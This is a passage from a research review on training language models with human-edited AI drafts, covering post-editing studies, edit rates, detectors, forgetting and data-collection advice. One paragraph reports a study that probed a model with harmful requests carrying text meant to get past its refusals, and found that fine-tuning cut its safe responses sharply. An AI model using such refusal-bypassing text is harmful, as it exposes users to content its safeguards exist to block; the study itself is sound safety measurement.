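| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 85.0 | 87.0 | 88.4 |

The 34.0 comes from the editing model before reinforcement learning, which made little difference to the scores. With Nemotron, for example, it raised the score only from 86.4 to 87.0.

With more drafts, more comments and a better model to choose among the results, the Nemotron system scored 92.7. In March 2025, this was slightly above DeepSeek R1 (92.3) and OpenAI's o1-preview (90.4). People also compared the full system's answers with those of Nemotron alone on 44 prompts. They preferred the system's answer on 16, Nemotron's on 7 and neither on 21. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 9% of the time.

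The last column is closest to the practice that post-editing might inform. The full system wrote and edited responses to about 22,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on only the prompts and final responses. Llama 3.3 70B's score rose to 88.8. Nemotron, which had written the drafts, scored 85.0 without help.

But the system also chose the best of several edited responses, and choosing alone can improve results a lot. Picking the best of 16 unedited Nemotron responses to each Arena Hard prompt gave a score of 88.5. The researchers did not train a model on responses chosen this way, so we can't tell how much the editing contributed. The editor was also a model, though it had learned from people.

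### The flaws that professional writers fixed

Most HelpSteer3 comments concerned how helpful a response was. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) focused more on prose style. They started with 1,057 paragraphs of published writing, mostly fiction from the *New Yorker*, and used GPT-4o to turn each one into a writing instruction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a new paragraph from each instruction. Eighteen writers with formal training in creative writing made 8,035 edits to these drafts, nearly eight per paragraph of about 205 words.

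The writers labelled each edit with one of seven kinds of flaw, which the researchers had derived from a pilot with eight writers. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. Overwrought prose, a lack of specific detail and inconsistent tenses made up nearly all the rest. The proportions were similar for all three models.

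The writers improved the model's sentences but mostly kept its content, and few edits added anything substantial. Replacements made up 74% of the edits, deletions 18% and insertions 8%. An automatic measure classed 70% of the replacements and insertions as preserving the meaning, although the researchers admit that their cut-off was fairly arbitrary.

The professional writers often disagreed about what to fix. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made an average of 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others 6.0 and 6.3. All three changed a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One shortened it to "The numbers stared back", another described them as "barreling over one another", and the third deleted the phrase. This variety is good for training data, but if only one editor in three would notice a fault, it will survive in about two-thirds of the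 texts that a single person edits.

The models often used certain grammatical patterns that were rare in the published paragraphs, and writers often left them in. Writers edited 54% of phrases built like "a mix of pride and" but only 27% of those built like "the weight of past grievances". The rest stayed in the finished text, much as *ci sono* did in Farrell's Italian post-edits. Using several models to write the drafts, as NVIDIA did, would not remove habits that the models share. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may have different habits.

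### How writers ranked the edits

Twelve of the 18 writers then ranked three versions of 200 paragraphs: the raw draft, a writer's edit and a model's edit. They did not know which was which, and none of them judged a paragraph they had worked on. The language model that wrote the draft also produced the model's edit, using examples of the writers' edits.

The writers' edits had an average rank of 1.50, where 1 is best, compared with 1.99 for the models' edits and 2.51 for the raw drafts. The writers' edits came first 65% of the time. For half of the paragraphs, the models rewrote passages that a writer had marked instead of finding the faults themselves. Their average rank was the same either way, so their weakness was in writing the replacements.

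The judges had all used the seven categories of flaws as editors, which may have made them more sensitive to those flaws than other readers would be. They also had no text written from scratch to rank. Including the published paragraphs might have shown whether an edited draft can match a writer's own work.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) followed up with *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, which used an expanded set of 1,282 drafts with writers' edits. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to list a draft's faults, propose a rewrite for each and then apply the changes. A model that has to name its changes first may be less likely to copy the draft, but the researchers did not test this.

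They also trained a reward model on the drafts and edits to judge writing quality. For each of 100 new drafts, they generated 20 revisions with the editing model and discarded any that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, the top-scoring revision and another revision chosen at random. The average ranks were 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random revision and 1.58 for the top-scoring one. Since the random revision was only slightly better than the draft, most of the improvement came from using the reward model to select a revision. The same may be true of NVIDIA's system.

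The reward model gives some evidence that editing moves a text towards unaided human writing. It was fine-tuned only on drafts and their edited versions, yet it chose the human-written text over the AI-written one in 99.8% of 1,120 test pairs, while GPT-4o did so in only 7.5%. This fits the finding that preference training can teach a model which way edits change a text. But the reward model may have learned to recognise AI text more than to recognise good writing. When people had written both texts, its choices matched expert judgements only 67.3% of the time.

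Chakrabarty and colleagues also used the reward model to compare current AI models with trained writers who worked from the same detailed outlines. The writers had a median score of 8.6 out of 10, and the best AI models about 7.0. But the researchers had first added 180 human-written paragraphs, scored 7.5 or 10, to the reward model's training data, so it was trained to rate human prose highly.

### How much editors change

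The best data on edit rates come from *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024). Ten open models drafted answers to 2,187 prompts from No Robots, a dataset of prompts with human-written answers, and 25 experienced annotators edited the drafts. The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of each draft, but the editors changed 70% on average. Some editors said that rewriting a whole section could work better than fixing parts of it. Even then, the core content of the draft stayed the same.

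The human-written answers make it possible to see how far editing closed the gap in length. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

| Task | Human answer | Draft | Edited draft | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended writing | 226 | 306 | 278 | 34% |
| Questions about a given text | 27 | 83 | 61 | 40% |
| General questions | 89 | 186 | 128 | 60% |
| Summaries | 74 | 143 | 98 | 65% |
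| Rewriting | 241 | 250 | 243 | 78% |
| All | 153 | 216 | 184 | 51% |

The doctors who edited GPT-4 and GPT-4o drafts had closed only 7% or 8% of the gap. Beemo's editors had instructions to improve style as well as correct facts, and the researchers discarded drafts that needed no changes. The editors closed the smallest share of the gap in open-ended writing, where a draft can influence the answer most, though length is a crude measure of influence.

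Artemova and colleagues also tested software that detects AI text. The percentages below are how often a detector gave a random human answer a lower score for being AI-written than a random raw or edited draft. Guessing would achieve 50%. The Binoculars detector achieved 84% with raw drafts and 61% with edited ones. A detector based on the probabilities that the language model Qwen2-7B gave to each text achieved 88% and 78%. An older OpenAI detector fell from 67% to 49%. Edited drafts kept some detectable traits, but not every detector picked them up. The editors had not written the human answers, so some of the difference between those answers and the edited drafts may come from the people rather than the drafts.

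Other writers change much less. For *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI*, Ivanova, Fedorova and Artemova (2025) surveyed 301 freelancers and asked 36 of them to write an advertisement for a local event with a chatbot's help, in languages other than English. Of the final texts, 58% had only minor edits, 16% had moderate edits and 25% had major ones. But writers could ask the chatbot for revisions before editing, and some had up to 18 rounds of interaction with it, so the draft they edited might already have been close to what they wanted.

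Small edits can be important. One writer changed only a few words to correct a factual error about food customs during Ramadan.

### Edited responses compared with responses written from scratch

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trained one model on edited responses and another on responses people had written from scratch to the same prompts. Misra and colleagues, for example, did not test a model trained on unaided writing.

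In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark the parts of a response they liked or disliked and explain why. The model then rewrote the disliked parts one at a time, and each step gave a pair of responses for preference training. This worked better than asking people to choose between two responses or using complete rewrites. The result supports using small, targeted edits as preference data, but the model wrote the replacement text.

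*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) tested the reverse, with language models editing human-written solutions. SFT on the edited solutions gave slightly higher accuracy than SFT on the originals, perhaps because editing made the solutions more consistent in structure. This shows that editing can improve human-written training data, but it doesn't show what happens when a model writes the first draft.

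Beemo already contains the texts for a direct test. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on Beemo's human answers, a second on its edited drafts and a third on its raw drafts. They would have to allow for differences in length, because a model trained on the edited drafts would probably write longer answers even if it learned nothing else from them. The comparison would also be affected by differences between writers, because different people wrote the answers and edited the drafts. A new dataset could avoid that problem by having the same writers do both, with drafts supplied for a random selection of prompts.

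## What the cases predict for edited fine-tuning data

The main experiments cover different stages between the draft and the trained model. In the table, "priming" means researchers tested whether a draft changed what people wrote. "Traits" means they examined the finished text for traces of the draft or changes in quality, and "model" means they trained a model on that text.

| Task | Editors | Source of the draft | From-scratch control | Links tested |
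|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences (Green and colleagues) | Professional translators | Google Translate, 2012 | Yes | Priming, traits |
| News and subtitles (Toral) | Professional translators | Rule-based, statistical and neural systems | Yes, but mismatched in two of three datasets | Traits |
| Vonnegut story (Guerberof-Arenas and Toral) | Literary translators | Neural systems trained partly on novels | Yes | Priming, traits |
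| Newspaper editorial (Scourneau and De Faria Pires) | Translation students | GPT-5.0, with two different prompts | No | Priming, traits |
| Summaries (Lai and colleagues) | People with writing expertise | Pegasus or a person | Yes | Traits |
| Patient messages (Chen and colleagues) | Oncologists | GPT-4 | Yes | Priming, traits |
| Wikipedia and software texts (Berger and colleagues) | Professional translators | Other translation systems | No | Model |
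| Amazon's translations (Dhaipule and colleagues) | Amazon's post-editors | Amazon's older systems | No | Model, with weak evidence on priming |
| Chatbot responses (Wang and colleagues) | Paid annotators | More than a dozen language models | No | Model |

None of the experiments both included a from-scratch control and trained a model. Any prediction about the whole path, from editing drafts to training a model, therefore has to combine results from different people, tasks and periods.

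The most consistent result is that edited text stays close to its draft. This held for the Stanford sentences, the Vonnegut translations and the oncologists' replies, and Toral's post-edits fell between machine output and from-scratch translation in variety of vocabulary. How close the text stays varies a lot. The oncologists kept almost all of their drafts' extra length, while Toral's post-editors restored much of the variety missing from the machine output.

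The effect of drafts on quality varies. Drafts helped the Stanford translators and the eye surgeons, but made literary translations and summaries of Reddit posts worse. A plausible explanation is that a draft helps when it is better than what the editor would have written in the time available. The eye surgeons' own answers were very short, so a draft could improve on them a lot. The literary translators could do better than the draft, so working from it made their translations worse.

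### How responding differs from translating

Unlike a translator, someone who edits a chatbot's answer often has no source to check it against, so more errors should survive in edited responses than in edited translations. Primary care doctors missed errors too, so even expertise may not be enough. The problem should be smaller when the annotator can test the answer, such as by running a program the prompt asked for.

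A response also has more acceptable answers, which should strengthen priming even if editors are no more inclined to defer to a draft. Suppose that a prompt has *k* equally good answers. An editor adopts the draft's answer with probability *a* and otherwise chooses freely among all of them:

Share of edited responses that give the draft's answer = *a* + (1 − *a*) / *k*

If *a* is 0.5 and there are two good answers, 75% of edited responses will match the draft, compared with 50% of unaided ones. If there are 100 good answers, the figures are 50.5% and 1%.

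Drafts may now be better than what an annotator would write. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), lay readers preferred AI writing to the work of professionally trained writers. Expert readers preferred the human work when researchers had only prompted the models, but preferred the AI writing after the researchers fine-tuned the models on books. Annotators have less reason to change good drafts, so edited responses should resemble the drafts more. This resemblance should do less harm when the drafts are good, and it may make the responses better than what annotators would write themselves.

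Human writing can still be useful training data. The models that the experts came to prefer were trained on books, not on edited drafts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes 30 models, each fine-tuned on a single author's work. For 28 of them, readers preferred the model's writing to expert human writers' work more than half the time, with a median of 67%. Models with more training text did not do systematically better, although the prices in the paper imply that even the smallest set contained almost a million tokens. The books were by acclaimed authors, and an average annotator's prose may not be as valuable for training.

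The last difference is where the draft comes from. Translators usually edit the output of a system that nobody will retrain on their work. The effect on a model should be weaker when it wrote the drafts itself, since training on its own unedited wording changes it little, and stronger when an older model or a competitor's model wrote them.

### Text close to the model's own

Besides being faster, editing may produce text that a model learns from more easily and with less loss of its other abilities. This is because an edited draft will usually be closer to the model's own writing than a response written from scratch.

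In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B Chat rewrite the answers in its fine-tuning data in its own words, then compared training on the original and rewritten versions. The table shows accuracy after training on a dataset about using software tools.

| Training data | Tool use | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
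| None | 19.6% | 29.4% | 13.4% |
| Original answers | 34.8% | 21.5% | 9.8% |
| Rewritten answers | 36.6% | 29.1% | 15.2% |

The model learned the new task about equally well from either version, but only the original answers damaged its other skills.

Rewriting also preserved more of the model's safety training. Yang and colleagues tested the model with harmful requests that included text designed to get past its refusals. Before fine-tuning, it responded safely to 88.9% of them. Training on Dolly, a general set of instructions and answers, cut this to 26.5%, or to 72.7% when the model had first rewritten the answers. Training on Alpaca, a dataset that an OpenAI model generated, also cut the figure, to 52.7% with the original answers and 86.2% with rewritten ones.

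Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, ran the experiment closest to post-editing. They had a small model answer problems, then asked GPT-4 to correct its mistakes with as few changes as possible. The table shows the accuracy of Mistral 7B after training on either these corrected drafts or other solutions to the same problems.

| Training data | School maths | Algebra | Common sense | Programming (MBPP) | Programming (HumanEval) |
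|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 43.4% | 20.6% | 68.0% | 27.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4's solutions | 59.7% | 30.2% | 72.2% | 35.4% | 36.5% |
| Mistral's drafts, corrected | 56.2% | 31.4% | 69.9% | 35.4% | 40.9% |
| Llama's drafts, corrected | 54.7% | 29.7% | 70.9% | 36.4% | 42.7% |

Corrected drafts beat human solutions on every task, even though GPT-4 often failed to fix all the mistakes. It made little difference whether Mistral or Llama had written the drafts. This suggests that a draft's source matters less for accuracy on problems like these than it probably does for style, which Ren and colleagues did not measure.

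Human solutions in these datasets can be terse, so the models may have benefited from fuller explanations. Ren and colleagues argue that fuller explanations are only part of the reason. They had GPT-4 paraphrase its own algebra solutions and sorted the versions by how predictable they were to Mistral. Training on the more predictable versions gave 30.3% accuracy, against 23.1% for the less predictable ones. The versions were meant to have the same content, but an awkward paraphrase can also be a worse explanation.

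### Why a model forgets

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measure that predicts how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. The best was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. It measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

KL(*q*, *p*) = Σ *q*(*y*) × log(*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*))

In a small experiment with images of digits, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting when measured in one direction and 93% when measured in the other. For language models, it explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues also used SFT to train a model on the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning, and the SFT model forgot no more than the other had. The choice of training text therefore seems to affect forgetting more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning.

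An invented example shows where editing might fit in. Suppose that a model words a correct answer in one way with probability 0.4 and in another with probability 0.2. It gives a wrong answer with probability 0.399. The remaining 0.001 is the probability of the correct answer in an annotator's own words. A developer could build the training data in three ways:

| Training data | KL divergence from the model |
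|---|---|
| Keep only the model's correct answers | 0.51 |
| Keep those and replace wrong answers with the annotator's wording | 2.40 |
| Use the annotator's wording every time | 6.91 |

Selection stays closest to the model, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other set of entirely correct answers is closer. Editing falls between selection and writing new answers. A light correction would normally be more probable under the model than a completely new answer, so real edits should be closer to the model than the middle row implies.

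The edits may cause much of the forgetting that remains. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to tokens where the model is confident of one word and the target contains another. Leaving these tokens out of training nearly eliminated severe forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. Human answers can contain many words that a model considers unlikely. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) reports that perplexity spikes were frequent in reference answers and much rarer in the model's own. When an editor revises a model's draft, most conflicts between the model and the target should occur at the edits. Those edits may be the corrections a developer most wants the model to learn, so leaving them out of training would defeat the purpose.

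Training data needs to be good as well as close to the model's own output. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that reduces forgetting by mixing a model's own answers to old prompts into its new training data. Using low-scoring answers worked worse than the standard method of replaying old examples. The paper presents this as evidence that closeness matters more than quality, but the result seems to show that a model's own bad answers are poor training data.

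A model's own text may also lose its advantage quickly. In pilot experiments for *One Byte, One Token* (2026), training a model on its own correct, current outputs left its accuracy unchanged at 49%, while four training recipes with data from other sources lowered it by 5 to 14 percentage points. Outputs from just one training stage earlier no longer counted as current.

### A simpler way to reduce forgetting

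A lower learning rate, which makes each training update smaller, may achieve much of the same benefit. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) found that a model learned more and forgot less than with ordinary SFT when it trained on its own attempts, guided by a copy of itself that could see the example answer. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) repeated the comparison, choosing each method's settings to balance new learning against forgetting. The table shows changes in percentage points.

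| Task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: loss elsewhere | Self-distillation: gain on the task | Self-distillation: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Law | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods were about equally good on chemistry and tool use, but self-distillation was clearly better on law. Joshi and colleagues also revisited the worst case of forgetting after SFT from *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which recommends training on a model's own outputs. With different settings, the model learned as much from SFT as from reinforcement learning and forgot essentially nothing.

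None of these experiments trained a model on drafts that people had edited. In the closest ones, a language model rewrote or corrected the text, so the result may lack human phrasing that an editor would have added. It is reasonable to expect some benefit from human edits of a model's own drafts, especially on reasoning problems. But until a developer has tried a lower learning rate, forgetting is a weak reason to avoid human-written responses.

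### Six predictions

Except where stated, these predictions compare edited responses with responses that similar people write from scratch for the same prompts. The percentages are rough judgements.

1. With drafts from a current model, edited responses will be at least as good on average as those written from scratch. The Stanford translations and the eye surgeons' answers support this, while the literary translations and Reddit summaries count against it. Confidence: 75%. A clear majority for the from-scratch responses in blind comparisons would refute it.

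2. Edited responses will be closer to the draft than unaided ones are. The Stanford sentences, Vonnegut translations and oncologists' replies all point this way. Confidence: 95%. Equal average distances from the draft would refute it. There is perhaps a 75% chance that SFT will also pass on noticeable habits when another model wrote the drafts. The main support is the experiment in which models learned literal wording from their training translations. If models trained on edited and from-scratch responses did not differ in length, vocabulary or favourite phrases, this part would be wrong.

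3. As drafts become more fluent and accurate, editors will miss a larger share of the remaining errors, but the finished responses will contain fewer errors overall. GPT-5.0's two drafts and Yamada's comparison of two generations of Google Translate support both parts, though neither study is strong evidence. Confidence: 70%. A missed error rate that stayed level or fell as drafts improved would refute the prediction, as would a rise in the total number of errors. Whether fluency itself makes people less careful, or the remaining errors are simply subtler, is closer to an even bet.

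4. Drafts will reduce the variety of responses most on open-ended prompts. Doctors agreed with each other much more when they edited drafts, and the annotators who produced Beemo closed less of the gap in length for open-ended writing than for any other task. Literary translation also gives some support. Castaldo and colleagues found that editing restored much of the emotional vocabulary in an Atwood translation, but one set of post-edits preserved only 31% of the emotional peaks. Against this, drafts lowered creativity by about the same number of points in two Catalan stories of different difficulty. Confidence: 75%. The prediction would be wrong if drafts made answers to factual questions converge as much as bedtime stories.

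5. SFT on edits of an outdated model's drafts will improve a stronger model in a few respects at most, and will often make it worse in others. Amazon's Hindi translations support this, and so does the fall in Llama 3.1's benchmark scores after SFT on responses from weaker models. Dhaipule and colleagues expect the same problem outside translation, wherever developers replace models faster than they collect feedback. Confidence: 80%. Broad gains in blind ratings, with no loss in any important respect, would refute it.

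6. A model will learn more from SFT combined with preference training on drafts and edits than from SFT on the edits alone, particularly when editors fix only some of the faults. The translation models that Berger and colleagues trained support this, as do the simulated editors in the study by Misra and colleagues. Confidence: 80%. If SFT alone did as well in blind ratings, with the same amount of training and tuning, the prediction would fail.

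Preference training alone is riskier. In Misra and colleagues' summarisation test with thorough editors, it increased the amount of editing the model's summaries needed, raising the score from 0.95 to 1.08. Models trained with the preference loss also tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim their output.

### When people should write first

For opinions, personal advice, stories and other open-ended prompts, annotators should record their own answer before they see a draft. A full response would be expensive, but a few notes on the main points and the recommendation may be enough. Such notes would have recorded the own view of the eye surgeon who let a draft's advice about washing hair stand, and a reviewer could have asked why the edited draft differed from them.

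This advice is an inference, since none of these experiments tested it. Writing first may also do little for accuracy, because reading the source first did not help translation students correct more errors.

Annotators can start from a draft when the task has a narrow range of good answers and a reliable check, as with many programming and maths problems. Ren and colleagues found corrected drafts very effective on these kinds of task. Where a task needs factual research, the budget should include time for that research, because an annotator paid per response has an incentive to trust a plausible draft.

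### Which drafts to show

By default, editors should work from fresh drafts sampled at temperature 1 from the model the team is about to train, so that SFT is less likely to strengthen habits the editors leave alone. The team should replace unused drafts after each major round of training.

An exception makes sense when the model is too weak to produce a useful draft. Using a stronger model's drafts can save time, and the weaker model may learn something from them. The team should expect it to pick up the stronger model's style as well, though using drafts from several models can dilute that style.

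Unless annotators can reject a draft without losing pay, a team is likely to end up with repaired versions of answers that should have been rejected.

### Why to keep the draft with the edit

A team that stores only the final text cannot use preference training later or measure how much its annotators changed. It should keep the prompt, draft and edited response together, along with the model version, sampling settings, instructions and time spent. It should also keep accepted drafts, marked as unchanged. An unchanged draft is useful for SFT only if someone checked it, and a very short editing time suggests that nobody did.

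These records also help when the model improves, because the team can check whether the old edits are still worth imitating. Misra and colleagues trained several models on the same edits by different methods, then chose between them during use according to how much editing each one's responses needed. This approach may suit a product with many users. It had the smallest worst-case shortfall of any they tested, including when they switched to a different simulated editor.

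### Why to write some responses from scratch

Without a control, a team can't tell whether its annotators agree with a draft or have accepted it without agreeing. For a control, it should choose a random sample of prompts and have some annotators write from scratch while others from the same pool edit drafts. Both groups should get enough pay and time to make a serious attempt. The team also has to check that the from-scratch group isn't secretly using a chatbot, since some translation students secretly used machine translation.

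If raters prefer the quality of one kind of response 60% of the time, about 200 independent pairs give an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 55% preference takes about 800 pairs. The pairs should cover many prompts and annotators, because a comparison based on 200 responses from two people would mostly reflect how those two work.

To test the effect on a model, the team could train one copy on edited responses and another on from-scratch responses to the same prompts, choosing the learning rate separately for each. Ren and colleagues used 1,000 examples for several of their comparisons, which is a reasonable size for a first trial on a narrow task. The team should then compare the two copies on accuracy, response length, variety and performance on unrelated tasks. It should also keep some from-scratch responses out of training for use in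 the test, so that a model doesn't score higher for sounding like the drafts.
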